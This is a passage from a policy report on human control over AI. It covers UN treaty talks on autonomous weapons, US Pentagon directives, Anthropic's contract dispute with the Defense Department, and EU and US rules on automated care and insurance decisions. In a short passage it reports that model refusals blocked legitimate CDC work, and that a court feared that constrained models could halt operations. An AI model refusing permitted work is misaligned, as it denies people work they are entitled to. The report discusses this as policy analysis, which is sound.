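The chair deleted the paragraph on production and transfer himself. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. But some observers had disliked the paragraph because it let states keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair had taken this exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

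The question of reviewing weapons after they are modified is likely to come up again, because France and the United States both named it as unfinished work. These reviews are especially important for drones that a software update could turn into autonomous weapons. Without a new review, an army might use such a drone under an approval that lawyers gave before the update, when it was effectively a different weapon.

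Supporters of a treaty also gained a clarification about which weapons the draft covers. In December the draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. Some observers feared that adding "identify" would exclude systems in which a person does the identifying. In September the chair put on record that the description depends on a system's capabilities, not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. Marketing a weapon as a pilot's aid therefore doesn't take it outside the description if it can also choose targets by itself.

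Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the cuts. Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegate said the group had not had enough time to agree on several topics. Both explanations could be true, since there is little time to resolve objections raised in the last week.

The cuts to the report changed the starting point for the next talks, where anyone who wants predictability or ethics back in the text has to persuade all the other parties. The cuts did not remove anyone's legal duties, because the report is not binding.

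### The votes and the November mandate

The First Committee, the United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee, decides by majority. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported 156 votes there for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/57, calling on the CCW's parties to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations". Anews reported that in October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution that the ICRC described as a call for states to negotiate an instrument.

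The First Committee resolution binds nobody, so a government risks little by voting for it. Other counts give a better idea of how far states will go. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states ready to move to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW.

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) opened on 16 November 2026. Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker agreement. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing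 an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". According to Yeni Şafak, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, they agreed on "develop" instead. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, spoke of "the elaboration of an international instrument", and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also used "elaborate". The difference between "develop" and "elaborate" may just be due to translation, as the French *élaborer* can mean either.

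The 2021 mandate, which the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reproduces, already used the same verb when it asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The 2023 mandate, which the United Nations (2025) repeated, asked them to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The task has since moved from measures to elements of an instrument and now to the instrument itself, which is real progress, though it took five years.

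In practice, delegates developing the text of an instrument will bargain over it much as they would in a negotiation, but leaving its legal form open affects what they can agree on. A government that might accept strict wording in a political declaration has reason to resist the same wording if it could become binding in 2028. Türkiye showed this in September when it stated for the record that "must" in the report only reflects duties each state already has.

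The mandate's subject may also limit the result. Thöni said the experts would clarify which weapons can be prohibited under IHL and which can only be regulated. A ban on weapons that target people is harder to fit into this framework if the case for it is purely ethical, but the ICRC also has legal arguments for the ban, so the mandate does not rule it out.

The experts met formally for 30 days in the last three years, and at the same rate they would have only 20 days in the next two. In September, the United States asked for more sessions each year and for subgroups on particular legal or technical questions. Panama, by contrast, proposed at most five days of meetings if the experts merely received another mandate like the old one.

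### What governments want and why

According to news reports, a majority of countries favour binding rules, while the United States and Russia oppose them. The September United Nations transcript shows a wider range of national positions, but countries stated these two months before the final negotiations.

| State | What it wanted next | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A group that remains a forum for discussion, with no new prohibitions | Existing law is enough, and states should choose their own forms of control |
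| United States | Several years of detailed work in the CCW | The group has not settled how IHL applies or when to review modified weapons |
| India | More deliberation | Rules should not hinder research or stigmatise new technology |
| China | A mandate acceptable to all | It supports developing rules within the CCW |
| Israel | More discussion in the CCW | The September report does not prejudge any instrument |
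| Japan and South Korea | More work in the CCW | The major powers need to take part |
| Singapore | Open to a mandate for detailed technical work | A premature treaty would fail without the states that have the weapons |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support | The process should preserve the September consensus |
| Germany | A new mandate to work on a "meaningful instrument" | The September text is a good basis |
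| Italy | Progress towards effective international rules in the CCW | The September text leaves room for further refinement |
| France | Negotiations, but it would accept less | Other states disagree about the mandate |
| Switzerland and Norway | Negotiations aimed at binding rules, possibly with non-binding parts | The elements are a sufficient basis |
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa | Negotiations now | After a decade of discussion, another round of talks would add little |

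Türkiye, which spoke at the session before the adoption, said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

China's statement is compatible with both a treaty and indefinite talks, so it is hard to count China on either side. Listing the European states together as supporters would hide their differences. Germany did not use the word "negotiation", Britain spoke only of meaningful progress, and France preferred negotiations but was ready to give them up to reach agreement.

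Russia argues that IHL already applies in full to these weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but would let each state decide what form that control takes. Austria replies that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. This seems right, because governments can disagree about something as basic as how large one attack is, and under Russia's approach they would have no agreed standard for objecting to each other's answers.

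Russia also says that autonomous weapons have big advantages under IHL and could reduce the harm from their use. Arkin made the same humanitarian argument, and the same evidence is missing here. Even if Russia were right about some weapons, a two-tier treaty could allow those and still prohibit weapons whose behavior commanders cannot predict.

In September, the American delegate praised the progress on control and human judgement and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply IHL to these weapons, but did not argue against a treaty. The exchanges would help experts write rules that armies can follow. They could also take years, and Yeni Şafak, again citing RTS, reported that the United States opposed a binding agreement in November.

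Supporters of a treaty answer that states can settle the remaining questions during negotiations. The ICRC's delegate stressed that the experts had completed their old mandate. The ICRC was pleased that the experts had affirmed the need for control and human judgement, but it criticised their report for repeating general principles without giving developers and users specific guidance. After the November conference, it regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate and said that the risks had grown during the year.

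### A treaty with the military powers or without them

Singapore gave the best reason for patience, which is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. If Russia, the United States and China all refused to join a strict treaty, some of the most capable armed forces would remain unrestricted. In talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, these governments at least have to explain their objections and help to write the text. South Africa wanted negotiations to start immediately, but it also warned against moving them elsewhere because separate forums could deepen the divisions.

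Including every government gives the least willing one the most influence over the text. Human Rights Watch accuses some states of using the consensus rule to block progress. The September session supports this complaint to some extent, since widely supported provisions were removed to obtain agreement. The powers may also decline to join a protocol they helped to write, and one that repeated existing law would change little even if they joined.

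According to Stop Killer Robots, Article 8 of the CCW lets any party propose a new protocol in writing, and if at least 65 of the 128 parties agree, states must hold a conference, which non-parties may attend. A minority of parties therefore could not veto the conference. If all 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted in September supported the proposal, it would have five more than it needs, but if six of them preferred to stay with the experts, it would fall one short. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the convention, which they adopted by consensus, so opponents could still claim a veto over its adoption.

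The General Assembly could instead start negotiations by majority vote, and the text would not need the approval of every military power. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states concluded outside the CCW in 2008, is a precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but supporters argue that such treaties still influence non-members by stigmatising a weapon and discouraging companies from making it. That influence has limits, as several European states near Russia have recently left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they fear an attack.

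Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons. An unexploded cluster munition is evidence that someone used one, but investigators may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or the software chose the target. A treaty made outside the CCW would therefore need strong rules on records and investigation, though its members could use them only to check each other.

Neither a treaty among willing states nor further talks in the CCW are likely to restrain Russian or American forces soon. A treaty among willing states could set a clear standard of human control for the many armies that have yet to buy such weapons, and could include the prohibitions that the experts dropped. The CCW offers a small chance of binding the major powers to weaker rules. The CCW talks are worth continuing for two more years, since the governments that want a treaty can use that time to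 draft the text they would take elsewhere. They are not worth continuing indefinitely, because the 2028 recommendation also needs consensus, so a single government could prevent the experts from proposing a binding protocol.

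## National policies and supplier limits on military AI

Until states agree on an international instrument, the degree of human control over an autonomous weapon depends mostly on each country's own rules, though it can also depend on companies' terms of sale. The United States has the most detailed public policy, and in 2026 it had the most public dispute with a supplier.

### Directive 3000.09

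The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which updated a 2012 directive, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version explains what "appropriate" means, as the Arms Control Association has noted. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said that no fixed level of judgement suits every situation, and that human judgement over the use of force is not the same as manual control of a weapon.

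The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that acts "without further operator input after activation", as quoted by DefenseScoop, so requiring approval for each strike would ban the weapons it is meant to regulate. A commander can instead exercise her judgement when she decides to launch.

In practice, the requirement still means testers must show that a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and lawyers must review the weapon. But an American commander who sent a loitering munition to search a valley for six hours could comply with all of this and not know that well-diggers had arrived in the fifth hour.

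Senior officials must approve some weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The table gives the main categories in simplified form.

| Type of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, engaging only targets an operator has selected | Not required, if an uncrewed weapon that loses contact cannot select new targets |
| Supervised autonomous defence of crewed bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks | Not required, if it targets only objects |
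| Supervised autonomous defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations | Not required, if it targets only objects |
| Autonomous jamming and other non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | Not required |
| Other autonomous weapons, including any that select people as targets | Required, though the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need |

Under the condition in the top row, the drones with terminal guidance used in Ukraine would need a senior review if a software update let them look for a new target.

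The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters most for human control because it normally covers decision-support systems. An army could therefore follow the directive fully and still give its reviewers 20 seconds per target. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA or the police.

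### Changes in 2026

In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV ran Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions, but the military is expected to move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would put the human on the loop instead of in it. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the new chapter is about the future.

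A presidential memorandum in June then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report. The deadline passed in September, but no new directive appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon may have revised the existing directive privately, as it did the targeting doctrine. A 2023 law requires it to tell Congress's defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, but not to tell the public.

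The Pentagon is also reorganising to buy these weapons faster. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported further guidance in December. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget and authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The provision was only in the Senate's version. Its testing clause matters because the directive relies heavily on tests, and a command that wants a weapon quickly may test it less strictly than another body would.

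### British and Chinese definitions

Britain's 2022 defence policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". This wording draws attention to more people than the American directive does, including engineers and testers. But "involvement" is weaker than "control", and the policy allows people to exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance instead of supervising it live, so the valley search might well comply.

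China's position rules out very little, although it sounds stricter. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five characteristics to be unacceptable, as the paper seems to imply, a manufacturer could avoid the category by adding a way to stop the weapon. The paper says that acceptable weapons stay under human control and that people can suspend them at any time. The weapon in the valley search would not be acceptable, because it had no radio link, but it does not fit the unacceptable category either. The paper is a diplomatic position and does not show what the Chinese armed forces require of their commanders.

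### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States tried to spread its approach through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in The Hague in February 2023 and revised that November. Endorsing states promise to conduct legal reviews, test systems, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train users to resist automation bias, and maintain the ability to deactivate systems that behave unexpectedly. The revision dropped a sentence about keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

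By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not. It is not legally binding, and no institution checks whether endorsers keep their promises. US support for it is now uncertain. Hegseth dismissed "Utopian Idealism" in the heading of the "responsible AI" section of his January 2026 AI strategy, which suggests little enthusiasm for voluntary restraint but is not a withdrawal from the declaration.

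### Anthropic's two limits

The same strategy required the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in its contracts for AI services. Anthropic would not accept the clause without exceptions. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all remaining restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

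Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be. The company argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

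Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, unless it accepted all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous to national security and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth then designated the company under two separate laws.

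### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day and published extracts from it. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The extracts cite Directive 3000.09, dated 2023, as the source of the testing requirements. A few days later, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

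OpenAI's clause on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's. It forbids only what the government's rules already forbid, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control each attack. If senior officials approved an autonomous weapon that used an OpenAI model, the published clause would not obviously prevent its use. Anthropic's term would have prohibited lethal autonomous warfare even if department policy allowed it.

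OpenAI argued that its agreement was nevertheless safer. It said the contract held the department to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if they later changed. It also said it would run the models in the cloud and not on weapons, keep its own safety software in place and involve security-cleared staff. The dated reference to the directive partly supports the claim about later changes, but outsiders cannot confirm it without the full contract. Cloud hosting rules out running a model on board a drone with no link, but would still allow a model to send targets to a drone over a working link.

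### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising official views on AI, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She wrote that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

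The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the designation under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, though it acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions". It upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

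The courts also drew different conclusions from similar facts about access. Lin relied on the government's concession that Anthropic could not reach its model once the department had deployed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. But that is true of any company that develops and maintains a model. Anthropic made a similar objection on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case and argued that the ruling could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Anthropic differed from other developers because it had openly refused two uses, and Henderson's dissent depends on whether that refusal can count as a risk under the law.

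The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. The court appears not to have decided by early December, so one designation was void and the other was still in force.

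### What a supplier can see after delivery

Anthropic's limits were only contract terms. According to the California ruling, the company could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the safeguard cannot block anything. The company could sue over a breach or stop supplying the model, but someone inside the department would probably have to report the breach to it first.

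Training a model to refuse certain requests has limited value because the model may not know how its output will be used. An officer might give a model a list of vehicles and ask it to rank them by how closely they resemble rocket launchers. An analyst might then check the ranking, or software might pass the top entry straight to an armed drone. The model receives the same words in both cases, so it cannot refuse one and accept the other. Refusals can also block legitimate work, as they did in 2025 when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude.

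A supplier that hosts the model on its own servers can see more of how it is used, and may be able to cut off access. But a company that can switch off a model during an operation is the danger the appeals court's majority described. Strengthening a supplier's power to enforce its limits therefore gives an army more reason to distrust its product. Independent inspectors with security clearance would be a better solution, because they could examine the logs and report breaches to Congress and the supplier without being able to interrupt a mission.

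Even perfect enforcement of supplier limits would leave much military use of AI unrestricted. Anthropic's limit applied to autonomous warfare, so it did not cover the reported use of Claude in the Iran campaign, where people approved the strikes.

### Whether a company should set the limits

The democratic argument against leaving these decisions to suppliers is strong. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and an army cannot plan properly if each supplier attaches its own rules of war. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A company's limit also lasts only until a competitor agrees to sell without it, and OpenAI's agreement showed how quickly the department could find one.

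Anthropic declined to sell its product for two purposes, and the department could buy elsewhere. This was not a claim to decide how the United States fights. Of Anthropic's two arguments, the one about reliability is stronger coming from a supplier, because a developer knows where its model fails, much as an aircraft manufacturer knows the speed at which a wing becomes unsafe. A limit based on reliability should change when test results change. The limit on surveillance was more a judgement about what the law should forbid, and legislators are better placed to make that judgement.

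Congress, as well as the defence secretary, can set rules for military AI. Hegseth's rule allowed all lawful uses, but no American statute sets how much control a person must have over an autonomous weapon, and the defence department can rewrite its own directive. Congress could put the main requirements into law, including review before use and a minimum level of human control over weapons that select people as targets. These requirements would bind every supplier and defence secretary until Congress changed them. In the meantime, a company that believes its model is unfit for a weapon has good reason to refuse to supply it, and a government that disagrees can buy from another supplier. Punishing the refusal discourages other suppliers from reporting weaknesses that commanders need to know about.

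## Rules for human decisions in care

Legislators in Europe and the United States have already set rules about who makes care decisions. These rules are useful only if they give someone the knowledge, time and authority to overrule the software.

### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

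- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 gives human overseers strong authority over high-risk systems. Arkansas nurses could not depart from the formula that set home-care hours, and a high-risk system that nobody could override would be hard to reconcile with the article. But the overseer's powers apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a company could argue that the overseer of its system needs fewer powers.

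The term "safe state" also matters in care, because a robot that lifts patients cannot simply cut its motors when a nurse presses the stop button. The patient may be halfway between the bed and a chair.

Article 14 does not mention time. Suppose a council officer must review 90 home-care cases in a 450-minute working day. That leaves five minutes for each case, but reading the notes properly takes 20. The software may have a clear manual and an override button, but the officer does not have time to use either as the law intends. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system (the deployer) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, although the Act does not specify this.

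The rule on automation bias has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe an uneven split of responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A provider can warn people about automation bias, but the deployer sets their workload and decides whether to penalise them for disagreeing with the software. A warning did little for the volunteers in Holbrook's experiment, who knew the robot could make mistakes.

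The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities. The Act does not require this second check when a system recommends cutting someone's care. Checking every case twice would be expensive, but legislators could have required a second check for large reductions.

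Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a system listed in Annex III to make a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main reasons for the decision were. This could help someone prepare an appeal, but it does not keep their care in place until the appeal is over.

### Which care systems count as high-risk

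artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits and services, including health care. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples, most of which the table simplifies. The last row comes from the law firm Taylor Wessing.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Program that distributes a local authority's home-care hours | Yes |
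| Program that ranks emergency calls, or patients waiting in an emergency department | Yes |
| Program that assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance | Yes |
| Program that checks claims under a health-insurance policy | No, because this is separate from assessing risk and setting prices |
| Program that summarises medical reports for a benefits officer | No, if it only summarises and the officer must review the relevant information in the reports |
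| Medical software that an outside body must assess before sale, such as most diagnostic software | Yes |

The Commission's examples are guidance and do not bind the courts. In its *Essential Services Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald described the classification guidelines as a draft on which the Commission was still consulting.

The exclusion of insurance claims is the most surprising, because a patient who has to leave a nursing home is in the same position whether a private insurer or a public authority made the decision. On the Commission's reading, a program like nH Predict would not be high-risk under the insurance category if a private insurer in Europe used it to decide when to stop paying for a stay. A similar program would be high-risk if a public authority used it to decide who was entitled to nursing care.

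The exemption for summaries depends on whether the officer also reads the original reports. An officer who reads only the summary lets the software choose the evidence, even though the law treats summarizing as a minor clerical task. An inspector would therefore have to check whether officers open the originals.

The Act may not cover simple formulas, because its introduction says that the definition of AI should exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A points system like the one in Arkansas might be excluded for this reason, although it can cut someone's care just as severely as a learning program can.

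Care robots have also become harder to classify. According to the law firm Cooley, in 2026 the EU moved machinery into a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements to the separate law on machinery. This probably affects household robots that count as machines but not as medical devices, such as one that fetches drinks. Requirements meant to stop such a robot from injuring its user will not necessarily let the user decide when it reports a fall.

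### Postponed duties and the military exclusion

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley explains that the technical standards were late, so companies could not be sure how to show that they complied.

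The delay will last longer for some patients. A company that lawfully sells a model before the relevant date can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, Cooley gives a date of 2 August 2030. A council that already uses software to distribute home-care hours may therefore have almost four more years to meet them.

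The duties may never apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements, while keeping the power to add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). The July amendment left these devices in the high-risk category, but Taylor Wessing expects the dispute to continue when the medical-device laws are revised. Manufacturers fairly object to proving the same thing under two laws. But a device's safety assessment does not necessarily cover whether a tired radiologist can tell when to disregard the device, which is the concern of Article 14.

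The Act does not apply to AI systems insofar as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, this is because defence is subject to public international law, which the EU considers the more appropriate framework.

International humanitarian law is better suited than product safety law to judging an attack, but it has no equivalent of Article 14, and governments are still discussing whether to write one. The exclusion also covers more than weapons. A program that ranks patients by urgency would be high-risk in an emergency department, but probably not if a company made it solely for an army's field hospitals, even though wounded soldiers need careful decisions just as much.

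### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

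An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person make the final decision. The EU's highest court considered this in 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first chance to interpret the article. A woman known as OQ had been refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

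The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) went through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this term broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so this condition was met.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

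The score was itself a decision because the bank drew "strongly" on it. The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

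The same reasoning could apply to care, although the judgment was about credit. Suppose a software company predicts how long patients will need nursing care, and an insurer ends payment on the predicted day in 97 of 100 cases. The prediction may then be the decision, even if a physician signs each refusal. This would be much harder to argue if physicians departed from the prediction in 40 cases. The court did not set a percentage. A high rate of agreement does not prove that physicians are deferring to the software, because the software may usually be right. To find out whether they are, someone would have to examine the cases in which it was wrong.

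An insurer that makes its own predictions cannot shift responsibility to an outside company, so the dispute would be about whether its reviewers really take part in the decision. European data protection authorities advise that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This advice is closer to meaningful human control than the phrase "solely automated", but like Article 14, it sets no minimum time for review.

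Article 22 of the GDPR is especially strict about health data. A company cannot base an automated decision on it merely because the decision is necessary for a contract. The company needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and includes suitable safeguards. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, but consent is a weak safeguard if an insurer makes it a condition of cover.

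The EU may loosen the article. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the Commission for wanting to move away from the general ban. In April the Council's presidency proposed a compromise that would keep the ban and its limited exceptions (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). A company could call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could also have made it. This change might matter little for health data if the separate restriction on such data remains.

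The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, so Article 22 is unchanged for now.

### American rules on coverage decisions

American rules specify in more detail what the reviewer must consider. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to review requests for care, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data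 about a group, and insurers must periodically review its performance and let regulators inspect it.

Medicare has similar requirements for the private insurers in Medicare Advantage. Since January 2024, they have had to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In guidance that February, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, said that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

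The woman with a broken hip from the earlier example shows what this requires of the medical director. Before refusing more days, someone has to do the following:

1. Reassess her condition at the time her coverage would end, including whether she can manage the stairs to her flat.
2. Read what her own doctor recommends and why.
3. Apply Medicare's criteria for nursing care, and not a stricter limit derived from the prediction.
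4. Have a physician or other professional with suitable expertise review the refusal.
5. Tell her the specific reasons, so that she can answer them on appeal.

A medical director who reads only "predicted stay: 17 days" and signs has not done this. The requirement to reassess the patient is particularly valuable because it produces information the software did not have. A court or auditor can also check whether it was met, since a proper reassessment should appear in the notes with a date.

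Several states have passed laws of their own. They differ mostly in how much influence the software may have.

| State law | In force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Automated systems may not make an adverse decision, even partly |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or change care, and insurers must report whether they used AI in adverse decisions |
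| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Mid-2026 | A medical director must personally review each denial on grounds of medical necessity and use independent medical judgement |

Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer can comply by adding one other reason to the software's. Texas's rule is the strictest, although it may be hard to tell whether software partly made a decision that a physician signed. Arizona's rule is useful even without AI, because it also bars a medical director from relying solely on a colleague's recommendation. Maryland's reports could help regulators compare denial rates with and without AI, but a difference would not prove that the software caused it, because insurers may use AI for harder cases.

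All these laws give the reviewer authority, and the better ones specify what knowledge the decision must be based on, but again none ensures that the reviewer has enough time. California requires insurers to decide most requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours. Patients need such deadlines, but an insurer can meet them by giving each physician more files. A regulator could ask insurers how many decisions each physician makes per day and investigate the highest figures.

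State laws also fail to protect many of the people who need them. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not help the patients in the nH Predict lawsuit. Federal law also shields employers' self-funded health plans, which cover most Americans insured through work, from most state insurance rules. CMS proposed further safeguards on AI in Medicare Advantage in late 2024 but decided in April 2025 not to adopt them.

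### A right to meaningful human contact

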